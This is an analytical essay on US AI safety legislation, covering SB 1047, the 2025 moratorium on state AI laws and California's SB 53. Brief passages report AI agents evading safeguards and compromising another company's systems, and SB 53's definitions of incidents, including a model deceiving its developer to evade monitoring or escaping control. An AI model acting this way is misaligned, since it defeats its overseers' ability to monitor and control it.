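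Some investors had called the risks science fiction. The professors replied that in that case companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". This is a reasonable answer on liability, since a company that is sure its model cannot cause a catastrophe should expect to pay nothing. It is a weaker answer on audits, record-keeping and legal advice, which cost about the same whether or not the danger is real.

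In 2023 Bengio had asked Congress for licences. Now he and his co-signatories listed the lack of a licensing regime as one of the bill's merits and called the bill "the bare minimum". Bengio (2024) also described it as a "light touch" first step in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, a reply to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill. Someone who expects catastrophic risks within years may still accept a modest law if the alternative is none, but the more modest the law, the less it can do if that forecast is right.

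Employees of AI labs made a similar argument in September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. They also said it was feasible for companies to test for such risks. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* repeats a count of 37 signatories who worked for companies opposing the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These employees had something to lose by signing, which makes their sincerity easier to believe. But the signatories did not specify how soon they expected the risks, and they gave lawmakers no test results to help judge the claim.

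AGI appeared more prominently in a letter from two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress. They wrote to Newsom on August 22, the day after OpenAI came out against the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) opened with the companies' race to build AI "generally smarter than humans" and said that developers might create systems capable of critical harm along the way, but did not predict when. They argued that past safety failures had caused no catastrophe only because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built".

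Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that the harm was still in the future, and most of their letter explained why companies could not be trusted to prevent it. They said they had resigned because they lost confidence that OpenAI would develop its systems safely and honestly. They called OpenAI's objections scare tactics, arguing that the company had already promised governments most of what the bill required and that it had stayed in Europe after similar threats to leave over the AI Act.

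Insiders had influenced the bill's text by then. The California State Assembly's committee analysis opened by quoting the "Right to Warn" letter that Saunders later attached to his Senate testimony. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), the committee recommended wider whistleblower protection in June, shortly after the letter appeared. News of OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements had come out around the same time, so the letter was probably not the only cause. Even so, the insiders' clearest effect on the bill came from an argument about secrecy that did not depend on a forecast.

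Some supporters avoided basing their case on AGI. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill and the lobbying arm of a non-profit research group. He told KQED that people could back the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. They only had to worry that AI could help hackers or foreign states take down infrastructure, or help someone build a biological weapon. This argument widened the potential coalition, but opponents could still point out that the bill also covered models causing mass casualties with little human oversight, which is much closer to the scenario Calvin was setting aside.

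### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Washington

OpenAI's opposition was more about who should regulate AI than how soon it would become dangerous. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, which had the necessary expertise and intelligence. It argued that states competing for the same few experts would weaken everyone's defences, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, while one federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who signed the letter, added that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought states should work on problems such as biased hiring software and deepfakes.

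The letter mentions AGI once, as the goal OpenAI was founded to pursue, and gives no date for it. Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mostly regulates. If AI is like them, a few more years without a law might be tolerable.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, although Kwon had objected to giving state officials enforcement powers over weapons risks. Wiener also called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based (Brice, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, 2024). With this point he answered the threat to move an office, but not the threat to withhold a model from the state.

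OpenAI had a better point about expertise, since a state attorney general does not normally employ people who can judge whether a model would help build a nerve agent. The bill addressed this partly by having developers consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and it did not apply where federal law preempted it. But those provisions help only if federal officials act. The central disagreement was over whether Congress would act before the danger arrived, and OpenAI did not estimate when either would happen.

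### Anthropic's two letters

In June, Amodei said on a podcast that the regulation in SB 1047 was too early and that the industry should first agree on voluntary safety policies, according to Goldman. In a July letter, Anthropic declined to support the bill as written. Its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote that present systems mostly were not capable of causing catastrophic harm but that there was "a strong likelihood that they will be in the near future". He also called catastrophes "still hypothetical" and thought the state might be wrong about how to prevent them.

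Dempsey proposed deterrence through liability. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but could decide what went into it. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. He thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

A weakness of this argument is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in the company's choice. A company that doubts the danger has little reason to prepare for it, and no payment afterwards can undo mass casualties. The argument works better for companies that already take the danger seriously and want freedom to experiment with safeguards, and for smaller catastrophes, after which the company still exists to pay damages.

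By August 21, after the bill was amended, Anthropic viewed it more favourably. Amodei, writing to Newsom for Anthropic (2024), said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years", or between August 2025 and August 2027. His 2023 forecast to the Senate, made thirteen months earlier, covered biological weapons but not cyberattacks and ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026. The new range began at nearly the same time but ended about a year later.

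Amodei argued that fast progress made rules urgent, and he doubted that Congress would act "in the necessary window of time". He also argued that ways of reducing the risk were changing quickly, so detailed rules might soon be wrong. He favored adaptable regulation, with outside auditors and a required safety process whose contents the state would not dictate. He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

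That schedule looks tight given Amodei's forecast. If misuse becomes possible in one year and the science can support detailed rules only in three, the public depends on companies' own judgement for the two years in between. Amodei seems to have regarded this as necessary to avoid bad rules, and called it a "genuinely difficult dilemma".

### "Hypothetical" risks and open models

Other opponents rejected any argument based on future capabilities. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who invests in AI companies, told KQED that Wiener was regulating "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". He would have preferred a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Wiener answered that other bills moving through the legislature covered deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and that "you can't do everything in one bill", as Goldman reported.

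Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, gave the fullest version of Ng's objection in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She said the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties, and no standard tests a company could use to check whether its model could. After the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, acknowledged improvements but still found no evidence to support the bill's core (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, since Californians could download models that people elsewhere put online.

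Lofgren was right about the state of testing, and Toner told the Senate much the same a month later. Her point about evidence is harder to assess. Supporters agreed that no model had yet caused mass casualties, but they thought this was because the dangerous models did not exist. The absence of past harm is evidence against their view only if today's models are a good guide to the next ones, and Amodei thought the trend showed they were not. Lofgren and Eshoo doubted claims of sudden leaps, citing research that the apparently sudden emergence of new abilities in large language models could result from how researchers measured them. Even if that research is right, models that improve steadily can still become dangerous.

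The bill's effect on open models was a more immediate concern. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and modify it. Lofgren feared that developers liable for other people's misuse would stop publishing weights, and that nobody would build a product on a model its maker could switch off. The final bill limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which answers much of the second worry. The first remained, because developers still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with their models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told Goldman that the rules could also apply to coalitions of researchers and public bodies, whose models help scientists understand AI.

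The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto in September, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". That description fitted the bill poorly by then, because the final text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee and made the quality of a developer's precautions relevant to its liability.

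### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted the supporters' main premise. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

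Newsom objected to the bill's design. He wrote that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. That objection suggests covering more models. But he also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, which suggests covering fewer uses.

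A law that regulates uses, like the one Montgomery of IBM proposed to the Senate in 2023, could satisfy both, but it would apply too late to a model that is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Newsom's objection to size was stronger, because size is only a rough guide to danger. But the bill used size to decide which models needed closer examination, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and whether a developer could release a model then depended on the risk. Missing some small models is a reason to extend such a law. To justify a veto, Newsom also needed to show that partial protection would be worse than none, and he argued only that it might reassure people too much.

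Newsom gave no date for any capability and did not mention AGI. He wrote that capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace" and that any framework had to keep up with the technology. He treated this mainly as a reason to make the law adaptable. He did not discuss two provisions that already gave the bill some flexibility: officials would have updated its computing thresholds every year from 2027, and developers would have reviewed their protocols annually.

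Newsom came closest to addressing timelines when he complained that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He apparently wanted measurements of where AI was heading before the state chose its rules. The request was fair, because supporters had sent him forecasts such as "soon", "within years" and "1-3 years" with little of the data behind them. But he didn't say what analysis would have been enough, and the bill would have produced some of it by requiring developers to test their models, keep the results and submit to audits.

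Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Eight California Democrats in Congress had asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi had opposed it in a separate statement. Because the message is a public defence of his decision, it cannot establish how much the lobbying mattered. Newsom was readier to sign laws about harms he could already see, and he pointed to more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

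### What each side took from the fight

Amodei had told Newsom that the bill attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters "underrated" the cost of unnecessary rules until very late. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since it would have had to obey those rules. Removing many of them also did not win over OpenAI, Lofgren or the Chamber. But the broader point was sound, because people who doubt the danger will judge a law mainly by what it costs them.

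Supporters also had trouble providing evidence, though this became easier with time. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group whose work informed Wiener's next bill. By 2026, Wiener could also point to reported events. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by his office, cited reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and compromised another company's systems.

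Opponents had won by arguing that the science was too young and that Congress should act first. Both arguments would be harder to use again, because the first weakens as the science improves and the second weakens with every year that Congress does not act. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" and that more work on standards would follow in 2025. That year Anthropic endorsed Wiener's new bill. It still preferred a federal law, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

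## The ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025

In May 2025, before California had passed a successor to SB 1047, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's agenda. According to the Energy and Commerce Committee's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, no state could enforce a law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" during that time. The last term could cover software that screens job applicants or tenants, so the ban went far beyond frontier models.

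A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, but the Byrd rule lets senators object to provisions that have little to do with the budget. thezvi called the moratorium "completely insane" and presumed that the Byrd rule would keep it out of the bill. The moratorium stayed in the bill, in altered form, until the last night of voting.

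The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was holding back American companies in competition with China, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reported. OpenAI had made the same argument to the White House two months earlier, linking it to a forecast of AGI.

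### OpenAI's request in March

The White House had asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700 submissions. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its submission, dated March 13, that American industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It warned that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". As evidence, it cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it judged to be at best equal to several American models in reasoning.

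OpenAI then listed China's advantages. An authoritarian government can quickly direct money, energy and engineers to AI, and can press countries that need infrastructure loans to adopt Chinese systems. Chinese developers can ignore copyright, and they benefit from American state laws because these are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year.

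In its letter to Wiener the previous August, OpenAI had said that federal agencies should deal with weapons risks. Now it proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". A company that took part would give officials information and access to its models, but would not have to accept binding federal rules on frontier security. In return it would get threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on "frontier model security", with SB 1047 as the example. OpenAI noted that this protection would need an act of Congress.

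Google similarly asked for a federal policy to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget. Both companies' requests were narrower than the House ban. Even if state safety rules for frontier models would help China, it doesn't follow that a state should stop enforcing a law on biased hiring software.

### The Commerce Committee hearing in May

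Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on May 8 with Altman and three other executives. The official record is *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Cruz opened by saying the United States could follow its own tradition of "entrepreneurial freedom" or the "command and control policies of Europe", and that it had to beat China.

Cruz modeled the ban on what he described as a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in the internet's early days. The original 1998 moratorium ran for three years, and Congress later extended it. It barred only certain state taxes and left other state laws in force online, so it is a weak precedent for suspending a whole field of regulation. Cruz also blamed European rules for Europe's economy falling behind the American one, which had grown to be more than 50% larger. But he attributed that gap to shale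 gas and oil as well as technology, and software rules do not affect shale production.

In his written statement, Altman said OpenAI was now "confident" of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told Cruz at a 2016 hearing that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. He called AGI a "weakly defined term" for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In his spoken opening, he left his script and talked about growing up with a computer in St. Louis.

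Two years earlier Altman had suggested to a different Senate committee that developers might need licences. When Cruz asked how harmful a European-style approval process would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He told Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". But he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned how the world works.

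Cruz's question misdescribed SB 1047. He said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and Newsom vetoed it. He also said it would have created something like a "California DMV for AI model registration", but it would not have required an official to approve a model. Schatz replied that he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. The witnesses had condemned a kind of rule that was not being proposed, so their answers have little bearing on the actual proposals.

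At the end Cruz asked all four whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" for states or "some form of Federal preemption". The first meant a moratorium on state AI laws. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach "sounds great to me". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD wanted "really thoughtful regulation" at the federal level, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI companies, agreed with both. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was the most favourable. He said the country needed time, and that the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", though the House ban did not provide for any such reviews.

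### The premises of the race argument

The race argument, as OpenAI and the hearing's witnesses made it, needs four premises to count against a state safety law:

- advanced AI is near
- the country that reaches it first gains a lasting advantage
- the law would cost American developers a delay comparable to their lead
- China will not slow down in the meantime

Altman's forecast supplies the first. It has some support, since Anthropic gave an even earlier date that spring. But both companies stood to benefit from being seen as close to AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts later gave a median date of 2050. Altman's loose definition also makes his forecast easier to meet. A system that solved complex problems in many fields but could not do most jobs might be very useful to an army or an economy without deciding a contest between two countries.

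The witnesses mostly discussed the value of being first in terms of markets. Smith said that winning the race depended on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, and that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant". His example was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Yet his written statement describes how American and European companies such as Lucent and Ericsson built the innovative products first and set the standards, before Huawei overtook them with the help of Chinese subsidies. Installed equipment proved hard to displace, and companies get their equipment installed through finance, exports and trust, which suspending state AI laws would do little to improve.

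OpenAI's own figures also suggest that a lead in capability doesn't last long. In its submission, OpenAI says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This is the cost of running a model rather than building one, but it means that an ability only the leader can offer today should soon be cheap to use.

A better argument for a lasting advantage is that AI could speed up AI research. Near the end of the hearing, Altman told John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that AI tools would start helping to create their successors, and that some people call this the "singularity" or the "take off". A developer that is a few months ahead when this process starts might pull further ahead every month. Nobody could show in 2025 that this would happen, and Altman did not claim to. But if it did, the first system to speed up research this way would also be the most dangerous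 one to get wrong, which is a strong reason to have outsiders test it before its developer relies on it. Altman said the moment called for "humility and some caution".

### How much delay a safety law would cost

Estimates of the American lead were guesswork. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, put China two to six months behind on language models and perhaps a couple of years behind on chips. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said the lead was down to about six months. Altman said only that it was "not a huge amount of time".

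A short lead can survive some delay, depending on what the law delays. Suppose the lead is six months and a law holds back each finished model by two weeks while researchers carry on with the next one. The lead falls to five and a half months and stays there, because the delays don't accumulate. A law that slowed the research itself would reduce the lead more over time. American developers would lose a six-month lead over the 30 months from July 2025 to the end of 2027 if they worked 20% more slowly than they otherwise would and China's pace did not change. They would lose a two-month lead if they worked about 7% more slowly.

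A disclosure law is unlikely to do that. Safety staff and lawyers can do most of the work on safety plans and incident reports while training continues, and the largest developers already did much of it voluntarily. Anthropic (2025), in its submission to the White House, cited a public report on its newest model and safety tests it had run with American and British government institutes. Fifty different versions of the same law would require more work, and Altman said he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, but the extra work would still fall mainly on compliance staff. An approval process might do that, because an official who takes six months to approve a model could use up all of Lummis's estimate.

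Altman did give an example of regulatory delay. He said that OpenAI often launches a product everywhere except the European Union and a few other countries, because they require a long process before release, and that Europeans get it some months later. This is good evidence that approval processes delay customers' access to products, but poor evidence that they slow research, since OpenAI stayed at the front of the field throughout. An American approval process would hurt OpenAI more than a European one because it would affect the company's home market.

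The most precise delays cited in the hearing concerned data centre permits, not AI laws. Smith said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, but the federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. He called the federal permit the biggest permitting problem in the country. If a few months could decide the race, Congress could have saved more time by speeding up that permit than by suspending state AI laws.

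### Whether China will slow down

Cruz and OpenAI both cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. That target is evidence of China's intentions but not of its progress, and leading the world in AI is a looser goal than reaching AGI. The witnesses had better evidence of that progress in DeepSeek. Su said that China was "certainly catching up" despite having worse chips, because there are many ways to do things, and Smith agreed that constraints can encourage invention.

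The United States can affect how fast China moves, as Anthropic argued in asking for tighter controls on chip exports, though China probably would not slow down voluntarily. Anthropic wanted to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market that runs advanced models well. It also wanted agreements with other governments against smuggling, and it wanted to reduce the number of chips that buyers in many countries could order without review, which was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $40 million.

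A wider lead would leave room for safety rules at home, as Amodei had told the Senate in 2023. The other companies were less enthusiastic about export controls. All four witnesses in May welcomed the end of a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports to many countries, although they accepted that some restrictions were necessary and OpenAI wanted to keep strict controls on China. The witnesses worried that customers who could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones. That is a plausible concern about market share, but it gives less support to the claim that the country had no time for a safety law.

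### Toner's reply, and an answer to it

Toner had told Hawley in September 2024 that competition with China served as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". Her complaint applies well to Cruz, who at the May hearing also used the race with China to argue against technical standards, which he called "often code word for regulations", and government guidance documents, which he compared to something out of Orwell. He treated voluntary standards and compulsory licences as much the same threat, without weighing the burden of either. Three of his four witnesses had just told Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, that the United States needed its standards agency to set standards for AI. Altman, the fourth, thought this could help but wasn't necessary.

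But her opponents can reasonably reply that a claim can be true even when people use it as an excuse. If the lead is only a few months and advanced AI is near, a rule that would be a minor nuisance in any other industry could matter, and a legislator who ignores the race is overlooking a real drawback. Each state may also judge its own law to be a small burden, even as the combined burden of all the states' laws becomes large.

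This answer works only against rules whose delays would use up much of the lead, so anyone who gives it has to estimate the delay the rule in question would cause. It has force against licensing with slow approvals, and perhaps against many conflicting state regimes for the same few models. It has little force against a single disclosure law and none against a law on sexual deepfakes, but the House ban covered all of these.

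### Anthropic's use of the same forecast

Anthropic sent its submission to the White House a week before OpenAI did, and the two companies agreed about most of the facts. Anthropic wrote that "powerful AI" would be built during Trump's term, warned about DeepSeek, and wanted the United States to stay ahead. Its definition was more demanding than Altman's. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work by itself for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its post summarising the submission turned this possibility into a prediction, with "we expect" them in late 2026 or early 2027.

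Anthropic's first recommendation was that the government should be able to test powerful models, foreign or domestic, for threats to national security. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, and to have federal agencies develop the tests with companies. If the tests produced evidence of critical risks, developers "should be required" to run them. As early evidence, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made worrying progress in supporting parts of biological weapons development. It said DeepSeek's R1 posed no direct danger of this kind but had answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner clearly had malicious intent.

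The R1 result supports OpenAI's point that American safety rules do not bind a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download. It also suggests that winning the race would not protect Americans from a less careful model released by a developer in second place, which is why Anthropic wanted the government to test foreign models too.

In June, Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*. As Quartz reported, he called ten years "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology advancing "too head-spinningly fast". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He wanted Congress and the White House to set a national transparency standard. He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. Jack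 Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, made the company's case to the House committee on China the same month.

Amodei's objection depends on when the ban would have ended. A ten-year ban enacted in July 2025 would have ended in July 2035, and the five-year ban the Senate later considered would have ended in July 2030.

| When advanced AI arrives | Years of a ten-year ban still to run | Years of a five-year ban still to run |
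|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, the early end of Anthropic's range | 8½ | 3½ |
| Mid-2027 | 8 | 3 |
| January 2029, the latest date that fits Altman's forecast | 6½ | 1½ |
| 2050, the later median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts | None | None |

If AGI is decades away, the moratorium would have expired long before it arrived, so people who hold that view need other reasons to oppose the ban. If AGI comes in 2027, the moratorium would have prevented states from enforcing any law about it for the first eight years. OpenAI's forecast is 2027 or close to it, so by the company's own dates a long ban would have mostly covered a period when AGI existed, and nobody had yet designed rules for that period.

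Supporters could rightly reply that the ban would not have stopped Congress from passing a national law in any of those years, which makes its length less alarming. But that meant relying on Congress, which had enacted no broad AI law by mid-2025. The ban would also have removed one of the main reasons for companies to want a federal law, the threat of differing state laws, before Congress had agreed on anything.

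### The compromise and the vote

On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee published its own version, which tied the ten-year ban to $500 million of new federal money for broadband, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. As a condition on a grant, the ban was easier to defend as a budget measure. At least on paper, a state could also turn down the money and keep enforcing its laws.

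Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate's wording would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. Inside Privacy reports that she and Cruz then agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. Cantwell said the new text "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" and called it another giveaway to technology companies, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The deal fell apart during the final, lengthy series of votes. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that on the evening of June 30, Blackburn joined Cantwell, the Maine Republican Susan Collins and the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the ban.

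The amendment to remove the moratorium passed 99 to 1 shortly after four in the morning on July 1. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the one vote to keep the ban came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced that he would not run again. That means Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium for weeks, voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because once the compromise had failed, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep the ban.

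### What the opponents objected to

Blackburn talked about children and artists. She told the Senate it was "frustrating" that Congress could not pass laws on online privacy or on deepfakes of an artist's voice and face, and said that the states had done so, Newser reported. She was leading a bill with the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons to protect people from unauthorised digital copies of themselves. Amy Klobuchar had described the bill at the May hearing, where she also said that Sony Music had worked with platforms to take down more than 75,000 songs with unauthorised deepfakes. Congress had been quicker on sexual deepfakes, and a bill against them was already on its way to the president.

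Cantwell opposed the ban on consumer protection grounds. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release on the amendment she co-sponsored, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, quotes her as saying the Senate "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Her examples were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

Inside Privacy lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the ban's opponents. The ban would have taken power away from all of them, whatever they thought about AI, and the governors' opposition made it hard to present the fight as partisan.

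These objections do not depend on when AGI arrives. A law against copying a singer's voice is equally useful whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2050, and a state's claim to govern itself is equally strong.

Some opponents did argue from uncertainty about the technology. IAPP reports that critics of the five-year version did not want to restrict states while AI was changing rapidly and Congress had yet to take up a comprehensive law. Amodei made a stronger form of the same objection in his article. A short timeline strengthens this argument more than any other argument against the ban, but the argument doesn't depend on one. A senator with no opinion about AGI could decide, from how much AI had changed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that ten years was too long to keep states from regulating it.

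Few of the ban's opponents rejected the race itself. "I am all for winning," Cantwell said in May, and afterward she said the vote would allow the Senate to work on a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI.

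## California's SB 53, 2025

The US Senate's vote against the moratorium in July 2025 left states free to regulate AI. About a week later Wiener, whose SB 1047 Newsom had vetoed the year before, amended a smaller bill, SB 53, to require transparency from frontier developers. The state Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, but that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so the vote is little evidence of support for the transparency requirements. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, the Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

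Supporters had mostly offered Newsom forecasts in 2024, but in 2025 they relied more on warnings that AI companies had published after testing their own models.

### What the law requires

The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

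A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects its model weights from theft. The law lets the company decide the framework's content, but the company must follow it. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

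The framework must address catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds as in the later FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

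Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk.

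The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. SB 53 also partly closes the gap described in the "Right to Warn" letter, because breaking a published framework is now illegal and existing law protects any employee who reports an illegal act. The letter also called for protecting employees who go to the press as a last resort, which the new rules do not do.

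Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
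|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model; do not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish a summary of the company's own risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

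Legislators had considered a stronger version. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) secured Wiener's agreement to require yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the requirement had been removed by September. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), for a hearing on September 11, lists other changes made to address opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies no longer had to publish their assessments of internal use. The attorney general also lost the power to update which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide.

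### The expert group and the problem of waiting for evidence

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead an expert group that would supply the "empirical trajectory analysis" he had found missing from SB 1047. Li had opposed that bill. Bengio, Toner, Harris and Lessig were among those who reviewed the group's draft.

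The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The report took its account of the problem from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts that Bengio led. That review describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on thin evidence may write rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence and capabilities suddenly jump, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the danger.

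Bommasani and colleagues argued that officials can use evidence from simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as from harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm. The example supports the general point, but it makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. Physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, whereas the same report says that the scientific foundations of modern AI are immature and that methods for testing models are "nascent and ad hoc".

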